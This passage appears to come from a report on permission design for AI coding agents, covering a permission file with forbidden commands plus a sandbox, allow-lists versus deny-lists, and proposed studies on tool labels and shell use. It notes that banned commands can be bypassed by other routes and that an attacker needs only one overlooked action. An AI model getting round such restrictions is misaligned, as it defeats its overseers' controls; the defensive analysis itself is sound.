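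*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a permission file that allows every shell command, then forbids web searches, several commands that download from the internet, and access to files that may hold passwords or keys. Banning specific commands doesn't block other ways to get the same effect, so the file also turns on a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what any program can reach. The sandbox probably provides much of the protection, since it doesn't depend on someone having thought of every command.

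If a designer omits a reasonable action from a list of permitted actions, the agent refuses a request it should accept, whereas omitting a harmful one from a list of forbidden actions may let the agent do harm. A forbidden list therefore suits settings where the serious harms are few and easy to define, as when a shop bars refunds to new accounts. It is a poor fit for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can send mail, because an attacker needs only one harmful action that the designer overlooked.

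### Evidence that would settle the point

Companies could measure whether their labels keep their meaning. Each month, one reviewer could see only the labels and typed arguments of a few hundred calls and predict what each call did. A second reviewer would check those predictions against the full calls and their results. If the predictions got worse over the months, the labels would be losing their meaning, even if every call still passed its format check.

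They should also record how much work goes through the least restricted tool, and why. In the software company tasks, agents with both a shell and 60 typed tools made a median of six shell calls in each task that used the shell. Mak and colleagues don't report how many of those calls a typed tool could have replaced. If most had no typed equivalent, the list was too short and reviewed additions would help. If most had one, the agents used the shell out of habit or convenience, and a longer list wouldn't change much.

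A company could test the remedies by randomly assigning its teams to have requested additions to the list reviewed within a day or within a month, and by giving some teams an `other` type whose requests go to a person. It could then compare how often each team misused a label or put an instruction in a free-text field. Nearly all the current data come from programmers, so the most useful results would come from clinics, shops and offices, where fewer people can write a script when the list lacks what they need.
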